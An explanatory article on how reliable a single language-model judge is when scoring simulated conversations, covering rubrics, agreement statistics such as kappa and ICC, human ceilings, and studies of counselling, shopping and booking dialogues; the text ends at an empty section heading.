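# Reliability of a single language-model judge for evaluating simulated dialogue

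## What does it mean for one language model to judge a simulated conversation?

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now hold conversations with customers, patients and people in distress. Developers want to know how their chatbots behave over a whole conversation, but having people hold and grade enough conversations takes a lot of time and money. A common shortcut is to have language models do both jobs. One model, the user simulator, plays the customer or patient. A second model, the LLM judge, receives the finished conversation with rating instructions and returns a score. The conversation is called a simulated dialogue because a model speaks for at least one of the people in it. This approach can save a lot of money. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) obtained about 17,800 judged conversations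 with 49 models for roughly $541.

How much people can learn from a single judge's score for a simulated conversation depends on what the judge received, what it had to rate, and what they later compare the score with.

### From scenario to score

*EMPATH* (Chacón Sartori, 2026), a benchmark of emotional-support chatbots, illustrates the steps clearly. It starts from a scenario made up of a short instruction, which states the behaviour under test and what would count as success, and a persona, which gives an age, a family and a way of writing. In one scenario, a 35-year-old woman insists that she is fine, only a little tired, but mentions in passing that she has not eaten for three days, has given her cat away and has cancelled her therapy.

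The user simulator receives this material and writes the woman's messages one at a time, each in response to the chatbot's last reply. Two chatbots that start from the same scenario therefore end up in different conversations. Software records everything both sides write, and the judge receives this transcript.

The judge's prompt contains the transcript and a rubric, which sets out the criteria and scale for the rating. For crisis detection, a chatbot scores 1 to 3 if it continues the conversation without addressing clear warning signs, and 9 or 10 if it recognises them at once and asks about plans, timing and access to means. The judge must first copy numbered quotations from the transcript as evidence, then choose a whole-number score, then justify it by referring to the quotations. The software rejects any score submitted without quotations.

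The last step is to average the scores. Chacón Sartori had three chatbots go through 19 conversations each, one for every quality on the list, and their average scores were 8.79, 8.63 and 8.05. These averages are within one point of each other, but on single qualities the chatbots differed by up to six points.

Changing the rubric can change both the scores and the ranking. Chacón Sartori had the same judge score the same 57 transcripts again, using five pass-or-fail questions per quality instead of the 1-to-10 bands. The mean score fell from 8.49 to 7.14, and Claude Opus 4.7 moved from second place to first. A "judge" in this field is a model together with its prompt and rubric, and a result for one combination may not hold for another.

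### The person, the assistant or the outcome

A judge can rate how realistic the simulated person is, how well the assistant behaved, or whether the conversation achieved its purpose. All three can be called dialogue quality, but a conversation can do well on one and poorly on another.

Rating how well an assistant handles a conversation can give different results from checking whether the user got what they needed. In *ToolTurns*, Gholami, King and Flanigan (2026) tested nine assistants that look things up through online tools. The simulated user opened with a vague request (when is the big game?), held back details such as the sport and the team until the assistant asked, and then added two follow-up requests. The researchers used one set of judge prompts to rate each conversation for consistency, relevance, efficiency, correctness and adaptability, and a separate prompt to determine, for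 each request, whether the user had fully got what they needed. The two resulting rankings of the assistants correlated at only 0.23, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. This estimate is rough because it covers only nine assistants, but some ranked very differently on the two measures. GPT-5.4-mini came first on quality and second to last on success. It made the fewest tool calls and wrote coherent answers, which the quality rubric rewards whether or not the answers meet the request.

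Realism concerns the simulated user rather than the assistant. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), a test of coding assistants, uses a judge that rates the naturalness and coherence of whole dialogues on a three-point scale. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) argue that rating dialogues one by one gives only a coarse signal and can miss patterns visible only across many of them. They also found that simulated users tend to volunteer more information and give more positive feedback than real ones. Even a competent judge may therefore give an assistant a good score because the simulated user was too easy to work with.

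### Scores, choices and references

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes ways of prompting a judge that later work still uses. In pointwise judging, the judge gives one text an absolute score. In pairwise judging, it compares two texts and picks the better one or declares a tie. With simulated dialogues, the pair may be two replies or two whole conversations, and the judge may also be asked which is more human.

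Pointwise judging scales well, since nine systems need only nine scores per scenario, while comparing every pair takes 36 judgments. But Zheng and colleagues noted that it may miss small differences, and that absolute scores shift more than preferences do when the judge model changes. Pairwise judging has the opposite problem, because a forced choice produces a winner even when the answers are almost equally good. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each, and also score every answer separately. The average scores within a pair differed by only 0.19 points for one model and 0.36 for the other on a ten-point scale, yet both models kept naming winners.

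Either kind of judging can include a reference text, such as a worked solution. In a small test by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 passed a wrong answer to a maths question as correct in 14 of 20 cases, but in only 3 when the prompt included a separately generated solution. Most conversations have no such solution, because a speaker, such as a worried patient, can say many reasonable things next. A designer can still give the judge evidence. In ToolTurns, the judge of success receives the tool outputs for the current request but not for earlier ones, so it can mark down an assistant for correctly reusing something it looked up before.

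### Repeatable and right

A judge's scores need separate tests for reliability and validity. Run-to-run reliability is how closely the scores agree when the judge scores the same text more than once. Validity is whether a score measures the quality it is named for, such as realism, empathy or success. Scores can be reliable without being valid, just as a bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too high is consistent but wrong.

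*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) calls the first property test–retest reliability and treats it as necessary but not sufficient. Yagubyan's flip rate is a simple measure of it for pairwise verdicts. It is the share of repeated trials whose verdict differs from the most common one. If a judge picks the first conversation in 43 of 50 trials and the second in the other 7, the flip rate is 14%.

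*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) shows that a judge can give nearly identical scores each time and still agree only weakly with people. Two small, older judges each scored 300 short answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100. One gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and the other did so for 92.3%. Their correlations with the average rating of nine people were 0.275 and 0.340, respectively. The more repeatable judge had a mean absolute error, the average gap from the human ratings regardless of direction, of 27.7 points. Its signed bias, in which overrating and underrating cancel out, was +23.0 points, so most of its error came from overrating.

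Repeating an evaluation of simulated dialogue can mean rescoring the same conversation or generating and scoring a new one, and the two are easy to confuse. Huang and colleagues had one judge score each finished conversation twice, and the two scores barely differed. They put the noise at 0.095, against 1.439 between judges from different model families. Chacón Sartori re-ran the whole pipeline five times, with a new conversation each time, and even the steadiest chatbot's scores for offering suitable crisis resources ranged from 2 to 10. That spread combines changes in the conversation with any inconsistency in the judge, so we can learn little from it about the judge alone.

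To establish validity, researchers must compare the judge's ratings with something outside the judge, usually the ratings of people who know the subject. Repeating the judge's ratings, however often, cannot establish it.

### Putting a number on agreement

The simplest comparison is raw agreement, the share of cases in which judge and people give the same label. It misleads whenever one label dominates. Suppose that people and a judge each sort 100 simulated dialogues into realistic and unrealistic, with this result:

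| | Judge: realistic | Judge: unrealistic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: realistic | 81 | 9 | 90 |
| People: unrealistic | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 82 dialogues, which sounds respectable. But if both sides had handed out their 90 "realistic" labels at random, they would both have said "realistic" in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and both "unrealistic" in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. Chance alone gives 82%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

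κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.82 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and negative values mean agreement worse than chance. The judge rejected ten dialogues, but people found only one of those unrealistic, and it missed the other nine that people found unrealistic. A judge that called every dialogue realistic would have had a higher raw agreement of 90%, but also a kappa of 0.

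Such tables occur in practice. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal summaries, one rating had 78.6% exact agreement and a kappa of −0.11. Some researchers regard this as a defect of kappa and report other coefficients when labels are lopsided. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) uses PABAK and Gwet's AC1, which estimate chance agreement differently and give 0.64 and 0.78 on the invented table. The same 100 dialogues can therefore yield 0.82, 0.78, 0.64 or 0, depending on the formula. If the judge is used to find unrealistic dialogues, the zero is the figure to believe, and the remedy is to test the judge on a sample that contains more of them.

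For scores on a scale, a weighted kappa penalizes small disagreements less than large ones, and Krippendorff's alpha extends chance correction to several raters and to missing ratings. Many papers instead use rank correlation, usually Spearman's ρ, which compares the order in which two raters place the items and ignores the level of the scores. If people give three dialogues 2, 3 and 4 points and the judge gives them 7, 8 and 9, ρ is 1. In *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark of long dialogues, one judge was 3 to 4 percentage points more lenient than the others, but all of them ranked the models almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.98 or above. A judge can also rank whole systems correctly, because errors on single dialogues average out, and still be unreliable on individual dialogues.

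The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between the dialogues, with the rest due to the raters and to noise. It can be calculated for a single rater or for the average of several. *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (2026) reports a single-rater ICC of 0.53 for four experts who rated the same 24 counselling sessions. If the single-rater ICC is r, the ICC for the average of k raters is kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), which gives 0.82 for these four experts. They chose exactly the same score 47% of the time and came within one point of each other 97% of the time. An abstract could report any of these four numbers as the experts' agreement.

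All these figures also depend on the dialogues being judged. If the dialogues are nearly equal in quality, there is little difference to detect, and correlations and ICCs drop for any rater. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a case in which a reliability coefficient of 0.52 was largely due to the set of responses, because a scorer that made no errors would have got the same value.

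Because people disagree with one another, a model judge is usually compared with the human ceiling, which is how well people agree among themselves on the same task. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, propose keeping a judge only if its agreement with experts is indistinguishable from the experts' agreement with each other. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, turn this idea into a statistical test. They draw several human labels for each item, replace one with the model's label, and check whether agreement within the group falls by more than a small margin. Across 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, models passed in 35.3% of 201 combinations of model and dataset, and in 47.3% when each used its best prompt.

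Human agreement can also be too low to serve as a useful ceiling for a judge. *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026) reports human ratings of 12 conversations with a virtual patient. The intraclass correlation (ICC) between raters was 0.13 for naturalness and slightly below zero for fluency and coherence, so a judge that matched those ratings would have been matching noise. Omar and colleagues advise against running their test where human agreement is below 0.2.

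### How judges became standard

Trust in LLM judges goes back largely to a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, collected answers from six models, and had 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which answer was better. GPT-4 agreed with these people in 85% of cases, and the people agreed with each other in 81%. This high agreement and the low cost made LLM judges appealing. *MindTailor* (2026), a paper on emotional support, still uses the human agreement in MT-Bench as its reference point.

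The 85% figure excludes ties. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time, and people agreed with each other 63% of the time. Corrected for chance, GPT-4's agreement with people has a kappa of about 0.70 without ties and 0.49 with them. Norman and colleagues, who ran 21 newer judges on the same benchmark in spring 2026, found kappas between 0.38 and 0.51. They attribute the entire gap between these kappas and the 85% to chance agreement, but much of it must come from excluding ties.

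Even at face value, the result concerns answers to set questions. In each MT-Bench conversation, the user sends two messages written in advance, such as a request for a travel post about Hawaii and then an instruction to rewrite it with every sentence starting with the letter A. The second message doesn't depend on the assistant's reply to the first, so there is no simulated person whose realism a judge could rate. Every assistant also gets the same messages, whereas a user simulator produces a different conversation with each assistant, and the judge must work out whether a poor conversation is due to a weak assistant or a difficult user.

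Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *RankJudge* that tests on single answers cannot contain some of the failures that matter most in conversation, such as an assistant contradicting in its fifth reply what it said in its second, or dropping an instruction given at the start. To catch these, a judge has to connect passages that are far apart. Zheng and colleagues had already found a mild form of this problem with two turns. When they split the turns across separate prompts, GPT-4 had trouble locating the assistant's earlier answer, so they had to show it the full conversation at once.

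## How closely does a single judge agree with people about conversations?

Reported agreement between a single LLM judge and people ranges from near-perfect to worse than chance. Part of this variation comes from the choice of judge model. Much of the rest depends on what the judge has to decide and on whether the people it is compared with took part in the conversation or only read or heard it afterwards.

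### From single replies to whole dialogues

The highest agreement figures come from narrow questions about one reply. *NC-Bench* (Moore, An et al., 2026) tests whether chatbots make the right kind of move at a given point in a conversation. In one example, a user asks about Wittgenstein's idea of family resemblance, gets an answer and writes "Got it." A chatbot that replies "Glad to help clarify!" passes because it correctly treats the topic as closed. One that explains family resemblance again fails, even if the explanation is accurate. The judge, Mistral Large, labels each reply with a move from a list that includes answer, paraphrase and acknowledgement, and fixed rules turn the label into a pass or a fail.

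To check the judge, one person labelled 60 replies without seeing its labels. The person and the judge chose the same label for 47 replies, a kappa of 0.749, and agreed on pass or fail for 57, a kappa of 0.899. Agreement on pass or fail was higher because ten of the 13 disagreements were between labels with the same outcome. With only 60 replies, changing two or three labels would move kappa noticeably, and with only one annotator, the test doesn't measure how often two people would agree.

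*Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) reports a similar result on a similarly narrow question. GPT-5-mini judged whether a coding assistant's message asks the user for information about the problem or does something else, such as summarising changes. Its kappa with human labels was 0.87.

The same study used another judge, Gemma 4 31B, to rate the naturalness and coherence of whole dialogues on three-point scales. Its agreement with human ratings of 360 dialogues, 30 from each of 12 assistants, was 0.70 for naturalness and 0.51 for coherence, measured by a weighted kappa that counts a two-point disagreement four times as much as a one-point one. Coherence is harder to rate because the judge must decide whether the assistant's turns, taken together, steer the conversation towards a solution and whether the assistant asked for missing details along the way.

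The judge did better at ranking the assistants. It put the two assistants in the same order as people did in all 42 pairs tested for naturalness and in 43 of 51 (84.3%) for coherence. But 12 assistants make 66 pairs, and King and Flanigan counted only those in which the human ratings differed significantly. We therefore learn little about how well the judge ranks close pairs, which matter most to a developer choosing between two versions of a product. Some of the assistants also had glaring faults that were easy for a judge to detect. GPT-5 often repeated parts of its internal instructions to the user, and Devstral, a smaller coding model, never replied to the user in 23–34% of its dialogues.

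### Have judges already reached the human ceiling?

King and Flanigan give no figure for agreement between people, so it is unclear how close 0.51 is to that level. Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues (2026) measured this agreement in *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors*. They took real meetings and debates, had language models write the next 30 turns, and compared them with what the speakers actually said next. Five doctoral students rated 54 real and generated continuations for consistency and collaborativeness on a ten-point scale, without knowing which were which. The judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, received the same instructions.

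The researchers correlated each student's scores with the average of the other four. The mean rank correlation was 0.521 for consistency and 0.441 for collaborativeness. The judge's correlations with the students were 0.546 for consistency and 0.586 for collaborativeness, so it agreed with them at least as well as they agreed with each other.

Huang and colleagues use results of this kind to argue more generally that human agreement levels off at a rank correlation of about 0.45, and that matching people cannot validate a judge any further once it reaches this level. Agreement about the quality of emotional support stays low even with 100 ratings per item. The disagreement partly depends on the raters' identity and culture, so adding more raters does not remove it. Human raters also favour long and fluent answers, and other researchers could repeat only about 5% of human evaluations in language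 processing. Huang and colleagues propose testing the judge in other ways, such as checking whether judges from different model families agree.

Huang and colleagues found individual correlations of 0.47 to 0.63 among their five judge families, which they describe as at or above the human ceiling. But these figures measure agreement among models, not with people, and models that learned from similar text can share the same mistakes. When the researchers compared their scores with the ratings that human supporters gave in real emotional-support conversations, the correlation was about 0.40, and only 0.15 with a measure that handles tied ratings properly. They attribute the low correlation to the ratings, which cluster near the top of a five-point scale. That may be right, but it would also mean that the comparison offers little support for the judge.

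Human raters sometimes agree more closely. The averaged scores of four experts who rated German counselling sessions had an ICC of 0.82, so a judge that reached only 0.45 against such a panel would have much room to improve.

A judge could also exceed the "ceiling", which is only the level of agreement that one person reaches. Each student in the study by Kamoi and colleagues had some opinions that the group shared and some quirks, and averaging four students removes part of the quirks. A judge that followed the shared opinions exactly would therefore correlate with the average better than any single student does. The formula for averaged raters gives a rough estimate of the difference. If one student has reliability r, the average of four has reliability R = 4r / (1 + 3r). One student should then correlate with the average of the other four at √(rR), and this ideal judge at √R.

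For collaborativeness, the observed 0.441 implies an r of about 0.31 and an R of about 0.64, so the ideal judge would reach about 0.80. For consistency, it would reach about 0.84. These estimates are uncertain because they treat the students as equally reliable and rank correlations as ordinary ones, but o4-mini scored well below both, with 0.586 for collaborativeness and 0.546 for consistency. It did about as well as a sixth student, or slightly better. That is good enough to replace one annotator, but a better judge may be possible.

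Agreement also depends on which model is the judge. With the same 54 continuations, Claude Opus 4 reached only 0.223 for consistency and 0.177 for collaborativeness. GPT-5.1, which is newer than o4-mini, reached 0.284 and 0.306 in its fast version, and 0.240 and 0.437 with more reasoning. Kamoi and colleagues chose o4-mini because it agreed best with the students, but they report its agreement on the same ratings they used to choose it, so the reported figures are somewhat inflated. Only one of the four judges they tested matched the human ceiling on both scales.

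### Strangers talking and customers calling

*Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2026) reports much less favourable results. The study used CANDOR, a collection of recorded conversations between strangers who had agreed to talk for at least 25 minutes. Afterwards, the speakers answered a survey about how much they enjoyed the conversation and how well it went. The researchers combined the answers into a success score for each of 1,636 conversations, and asked four fairly small open models to rate the same conversations from 0 to 10.

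The highest rank correlations were 0.32, for Phi-4-Multimodal listening to the recordings, and 0.28, for Qwen3.5-27B reading transcripts. Both figures come from the best of several prompts. The other combinations of model and input ranged from 0.09 to 0.24. Of the 1,636 conversations, 1,510 were in the middle category of success, so even a good judge had few clear differences to find.

To test the judges on clear differences, the researchers paired each of the 91 most successful conversations with each of the 35 least successful. The judges' scores identified the more successful conversation in up to 94.3% of the 3,185 pairs, but always choosing the longer transcript was right in 83.2%. On 1,000 more ordinary pairs, no judge got above 66.4%, and choosing the longer transcript got 61.3%. Asking the judge to compare the two conversations directly did not help, partly because two of the models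 mostly chose whichever came first.

The second test used 200 phone calls. In each, a person called an agent to book a flight for two or rebook one passenger. The agent was either a human or one of four AI voice systems. For each task, such as a particular route and date, the researchers recorded one call with each of the five agents. About four raters per task then compared the five calls in pairs and decided which agent handled the task better and which sounded more human.

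| How often each picks the call that most raters preferred | Handling the task | Sounding human |
|---|---|---|
| One rater, compared with the others | 84.2% | 86.7% |
| Always choosing the shorter call | 65.0% | 60.4% |
| Best judge | 64.7% | 67.2% |
| Worst judge | 38.4% | 37.9% |

Züfle and colleagues tried nine combinations of model and input on both questions. Only one of the 18 results beat the rule of choosing the shorter call: Phi-4-Multimodal, which listened to the audio, scored 67.2% for sounding human. Judges that read transcripts can't hear a voice, so they were at a disadvantage on that question. But a transcript should show fairly well how an agent handled a booking, and no judge beat the rule on that question either. The 64.7% is the average of one judge's results on two automatic transcripts of the same calls, and those results were about 17 percentage points apart.

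Greater length is associated with better conversations in CANDOR but worse ones in the phone calls, presumably because strangers who are enjoying a conversation keep talking, while people who want to change a flight would like the call to be over. A judge that always preferred longer conversations would therefore score well on CANDOR and badly on the phone calls. For this reason, a judge's accuracy should be compared with that of a simple length rule. An accuracy of 94.3% is much less impressive against the rule's 83.2% than against the 50% expected from guessing.

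All four models were small by 2026 standards, and none was trained for the task. A stronger judge might do better on the calls, where people agreed with each other often enough to show that the calls contained the information needed to judge them. It is harder to predict how a stronger judge would do on CANDOR, because the reference scores come from the speakers themselves and the researchers did not ask outsiders to rate the conversations. A correlation of 0.32 could mean that the judge missed what any listener would have noticed, or that the speakers never showed how they felt.

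### Whose opinion does a judge reproduce?

*ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) collected both kinds of rating. Its 897 paid participants shopped for clothes by chatting with an automated recommender, producing 4,146 conversations. About a fifth of the shopping tasks used a deliberately bad recommender, which misread keywords, dwelt on irrelevant trivia and searched a catalogue it could only partly read. After each task, the shoppers reviewed the conversation and recorded how they had felt at each turn, for example satisfied or frustrated.

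A judge then read the conversations and estimated the shoppers' satisfaction and frustration. Human raters who had not taken part did the same. This allows three comparisons: the judge with the shoppers, the raters with the shoppers, and the judge with the raters.

The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of rated items and asks whether two raters put them in the same order:

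τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

| Kendall's tau | Satisfaction | Frustration |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and shoppers | 0.165 | 0.168 |
| Outside raters and shoppers | 0.155 | 0.12 |
| Judge and outside raters | 0.579 | 0.485 |

If there were no ties, a tau of 0.165 would mean that the judge and the shoppers put 58% of pairs in the same order, and a tau of 0.579 would mean 79%. Guessing would give 50%. Real ratings contain many ties, so these percentages are only a guide.

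The judge and the outside human raters who read the conversations were both bad at telling how satisfied the shoppers were, though the judge was very slightly better. The judge's ratings matched the outside raters' fairly well. Both picked up the same signs in the text and drew similar conclusions, which often differed from how the shoppers felt.

Meshi and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to feelings that shoppers don't express. A shopper can type "great, thanks" and leave annoyed, and the transcript won't show it. Another possible cause is that the shoppers used different standards, so that some may have answered "satisfied" when others who felt the same would have said "fine, I suppose". The judge applies the same prompt to everyone. Differing standards would lower any outsider's agreement with the shoppers, however well the outsider understood each conversation.

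How good the judge looks depends on whose ratings it is compared with. If the researchers had asked only outside raters, they would have reported a respectable 0.579 for satisfaction and had no reason to suspect a problem. Most validation studies of LLM judges use outside raters, so they measure how well a judge can stand in for another reader, not whether its "user satisfaction" score tracks how satisfied users are.

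A judge's satisfaction score for a simulated dialogue can't be compared with the customer's own rating, because no real customer took part. At best, the score estimates what an onlooker would say about the text. To connect it with real customers, researchers need separate evidence from conversations that real customers took part in and reported on.

### Gaps that come out too large or too small

Developers often care more about the difference between two systems than about a single score. In ConvApparel, the judge, like the shoppers, rated conversations with the good recommender as more satisfying and less frustrating. But it exaggerated the difference by giving the good recommender higher satisfaction and lower frustration scores than the shoppers did. A company that relied on this judge would overestimate how much an improved recommender would please its customers.

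In a study of emotional-support chatbots, the judge mostly made the opposite error. Heo, Jin and Jo (2026), in *Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models*, trained a user simulator on Reddit conversations to play people who resist advice or reveal little about themselves. Chatbots scored worse with this simulator than with an older, more cooperative one. To rule out that the judge, GPT-4o-mini, was scoring the chatbots lower because of the simulated person's bad mood, the researchers asked two graduate students in clinical psychology to rate 60 of the dialogues with the same five-point rubric.

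| Skill of the chatbot | Drop in students' ratings | Drop in judge's ratings | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | 1.17 | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| Comforting | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Suggestions | 1.58 | 1.07 | 0.74 |
| Sharing experience | 0.42 | 1.07 | 0.40 |
| Informativeness | 1.92 | 1.47 | 0.67 |

The students also rated the chatbots lower with the difficult simulator, so the drop was not just due to how the judge reacts to negative messages. The students' ratings fell more than the judge's on four of the five skills, but on sharing experience the judge's fell more than twice as much as theirs. The average drops across the five skills, 1.20 and 1.03 points, look close only because these differences partly cancel.

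In both studies, the judge got the direction of the difference right but its size wrong. We can't conclude from them that judges exaggerate differences in shopping and understate them in counselling, because the studies also used different models, scales, prompts and human raters. Meshi and colleagues compared their judge with the people in the conversation, while Heo and colleagues compared theirs with only two trained readers. Even a single judge on a single set of dialogues erred in both directions, so no fixed correction factor would have repaired its scores.

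### What a judge can find on the page

In the emotional-support study, the judge's rankings came closest to the students' for giving suggestions (a correlation of 0.74) and information (0.67), which are easy to identify in the text. The correlation was only 0.38 for comforting, which depends more on how the person receives the reply. ConvApparel shows a similar difference. The judge and the outside raters agreed 81.3% of the time on whether the shopper had accepted a recommendation, although this figure is not corrected for chance.

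Kamoi and colleagues provide a closer comparison because they asked the same judges both broad and narrow questions. The judges and the five students scored whole conversations, and also marked individual turns for ten kinds of behaviour in 36 conversations totalling 1,080 turns. Claude Opus 4's overall scores had barely correlated with the students', but its counts of specific behaviours agreed with theirs much better. The correlation was 0.79 for interruptions, 0.59 for persistent disagreement, and between 0.53 and 0.56 for going off topic, evading a question and being unclear.

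A narrow question is not enough to produce agreement if the behaviour is rare or takes some inference to spot. The students marked a misunderstanding in fewer than five of the 1,080 turns on average, and their agreement on which conversations contained one was practically zero. For logical contradictions, which require a reader to connect two separate remarks, o4-mini's correlation with the students was 0.04. In the booking calls, the observable question of whether an agent completed the booking became a broader judgment when both agents had completed it, because the raters then had to decide which had done it better.

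Even when a judge finds the right conversations, it can get the frequency wrong. The correlation between o4-mini and the students for unclear remarks was fairly high, at 0.67, but o4-mini marked 42 turns as unclear, while the students marked an average of 9.8. It also found 38 evasive answers to their 16.8, and only 12 interruptions to their 33.4. These errors matter less when the same judge counts both real and simulated conversations, as long as it makes them equally in both. They are a serious problem for anyone using the counts to estimate how often people in meetings are unclear, since the judge's count is about four times the students'.

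Narrow counts can also reveal problems that an overall score misses. Kamoi and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on real meetings and debates and had it write continuations one turn at a time. The judge gave these 5.3 for consistency and 5.7 for collaborativeness, nearly the same as the 5.2 and 5.7 it gave the real conversations. But when the same judge marked individual turns, it found 3.8 repetitions per 30 turns in the continuations, compared with 0.7 in the real conversations. In one simulated business meeting, the manager, the designer and a colleague do little more than agree with each other, saying "Exactly", "That's right" and "Alright" one after another.

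## If a judge gives the same score every time, is the score right?

A score that a judge gives every time is not necessarily right, whether the judge is a recent model or one of the small, older ones in Tiwari's test. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) measured how repeatable four recent judges' scores were and how close they were to experts' scores on the same simulated counselling sessions.

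### Eighteen counselling sessions

The researchers assessed the sessions by the standards of motivational interviewing, a style of counselling in which clients voice their own reasons for changing instead of hearing them from the counsellor. Practitioners call a client's arguments for change "change talk" and arguments for leaving things as they are "sustain talk".

All 18 sessions are in Japanese and concern a problem at work. Claude 3 Opus played six clients, one woman and one man from each of three age groups (20s, 40s and 60s). Each client had a ten-exchange session with each of three AI counsellors. The first counsellor was GPT-4-turbo with a one-line instruction to be supportive and encouraging. The second was GPT-4-turbo with a structured prompt, which set out seven steps in a fixed order and instructed the model to reflect the client's words back twice before each new question. The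 third was Claude 3 Opus with the same structured prompt.

Fifteen counselling experts, 11 of whom had at least ten years' experience, rated the sessions from 1 to 5 in half-point steps without knowing which counsellor was which. They rated how well the counsellor encouraged change talk, how well it softened sustain talk, its partnership with the client, its empathy and its overall quality. Eight to ten experts rated each session. The judges were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, all at their highest reasoning setting. Each judge scored every session three times on every scale, in separate calls.

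### Repeatable scores at the wrong level

The table gives the gap between each judge's average score and the experts' average. The number in brackets is the intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single run, which measures the judge's agreement with itself.

| Scale | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging change talk | +0.73 (0.85) | +0.83 (0.94) | −0.08 (0.86) | +0.12 (0.96) |
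| Softening sustain talk | +1.18 (0.66) | +1.50 (0.38) | +0.93 (0.33) | +0.99 (0.46) |
| Partnership | +0.76 (0.92) | +0.46 (0.95) | −0.02 (0.90) | +0.37 (0.93) |
| Empathy | +0.99 (0.92) | +0.69 (0.84) | +0.42 (0.85) | +0.62 (0.93) |
| Overall quality | +1.53 (0.72) | +1.93 (0.51) | +1.17 (0.82) | +1.37 (0.81) |

The ICCs range from 0.33 to 0.96, but a high ICC does not mean that a judge's scores are close to the experts'. Gemini's scores for change talk were more repeatable than Opus's, but they were 0.83 points higher than the experts', while Opus's were within 0.1 points. GPT-5.5 rated the 12 sessions with the structured prompt 36 times in total and gave an empathy score of 4 every time. The experts' average scores for the two counsellors in those sessions were 3.1 and 3.2.

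Averaging several runs reduces noise but doesn't close the gap between the judge's scores and the experts'. For Opus's overall scores, averaging three runs raises the ICC from 0.82 to 0.93, but the average is still 1.17 points too high. More reasoning didn't reliably help either. Kiuchi and colleagues also ran three of the judges at lower reasoning settings, and all three came closer to the experts on overall quality (Opus was 0.83 points too high instead of 1.17), though the higher settings did slightly better on sustain talk.

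A low ICC is also easy to misread. If a judge gives nearly every session the same score, an occasional half-point variation is enough to lower the ICC. Opus has the lowest ICC in the table, 0.33 for sustain talk, yet it gave GPT-4-turbo with the one-line instruction exactly 4 on that scale in all 18 ratings. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) makes a related criticism, that the usual consistency checks don't separate the judge's properties from those of the texts it scored.

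Subtracting Opus's average leniency from its scores would remove little of the error. Opus scored 0.49 points above the experts on average across the five scales. Subtracting 0.49 from every score would reduce the average size of the five gaps only from 0.52 to 0.45, leaving its scores for change talk and partnership about half a point too low and its overall scores 0.68 too high. A separate correction for each scale would do better on these sessions, but it would be the same for all three counsellors, and the judges' errors differed between counsellors. Opus overrated the overall quality of GPT-4-turbo by 1.64 points with the one-line instruction and by 0.75 with the structured prompt.

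### Telling the counsellors apart

Kiuchi and colleagues therefore treat a judge's power to distinguish between conditions, here the three counsellors, as a property of its own, separate from repeatability and from closeness to the experts. These are the average scores for overall quality:

| Counsellor | Experts | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
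| GPT-4-turbo, one-line instruction | 2.39 | 4.61 | 4.72 | 4.03 | 4.44 |
| GPT-4-turbo, structured prompt | 3.22 | 4.14 | 4.92 | 3.97 | 3.97 |
| Claude 3 Opus, structured prompt | 3.25 | 4.69 | 5.00 | 4.36 | 4.53 |

The experts rated GPT-4-turbo 0.83 points higher with the structured prompt than without it. GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 rated it 0.47 points lower with the prompt, and Opus gave the two versions almost the same score. A developer who relied on GPT-5.5 or Fable 5 would have rejected the better prompt. Gemini's overall quality scores were the furthest from the experts', but it was the only judge that clearly ranked the two versions in the same order as the experts, although its scores for them differed by only 0.2 points.

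On partnership, all four judges agreed with the experts that the structured prompt was better, but Gemini exaggerated the improvement, putting it at 2.92 points compared with the experts' 1.11. Gemini scored the weaker counsellor too low and the better one too high. These errors partly cancel in its average gap of +0.46, but its scores for single sessions were off by 0.92 on average.

The reversal on overall quality may come partly from the rubric. The judges' instructions defined this scale by the counsellor's attitude: acceptance, empathy, openness and belief in the client's strengths. GPT-4-turbo with the one-line instruction wrote to one client, "I'm cheering for you wholeheartedly!" That fits the top of the scale even if the counselling achieved little. Kiuchi and colleagues describe the experts' version as a summary of overall counsellor quality, which leaves more room to mark down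 premature advice. A clearer rubric might have narrowed the gap, but the study didn't test one.

### Resistance that never came

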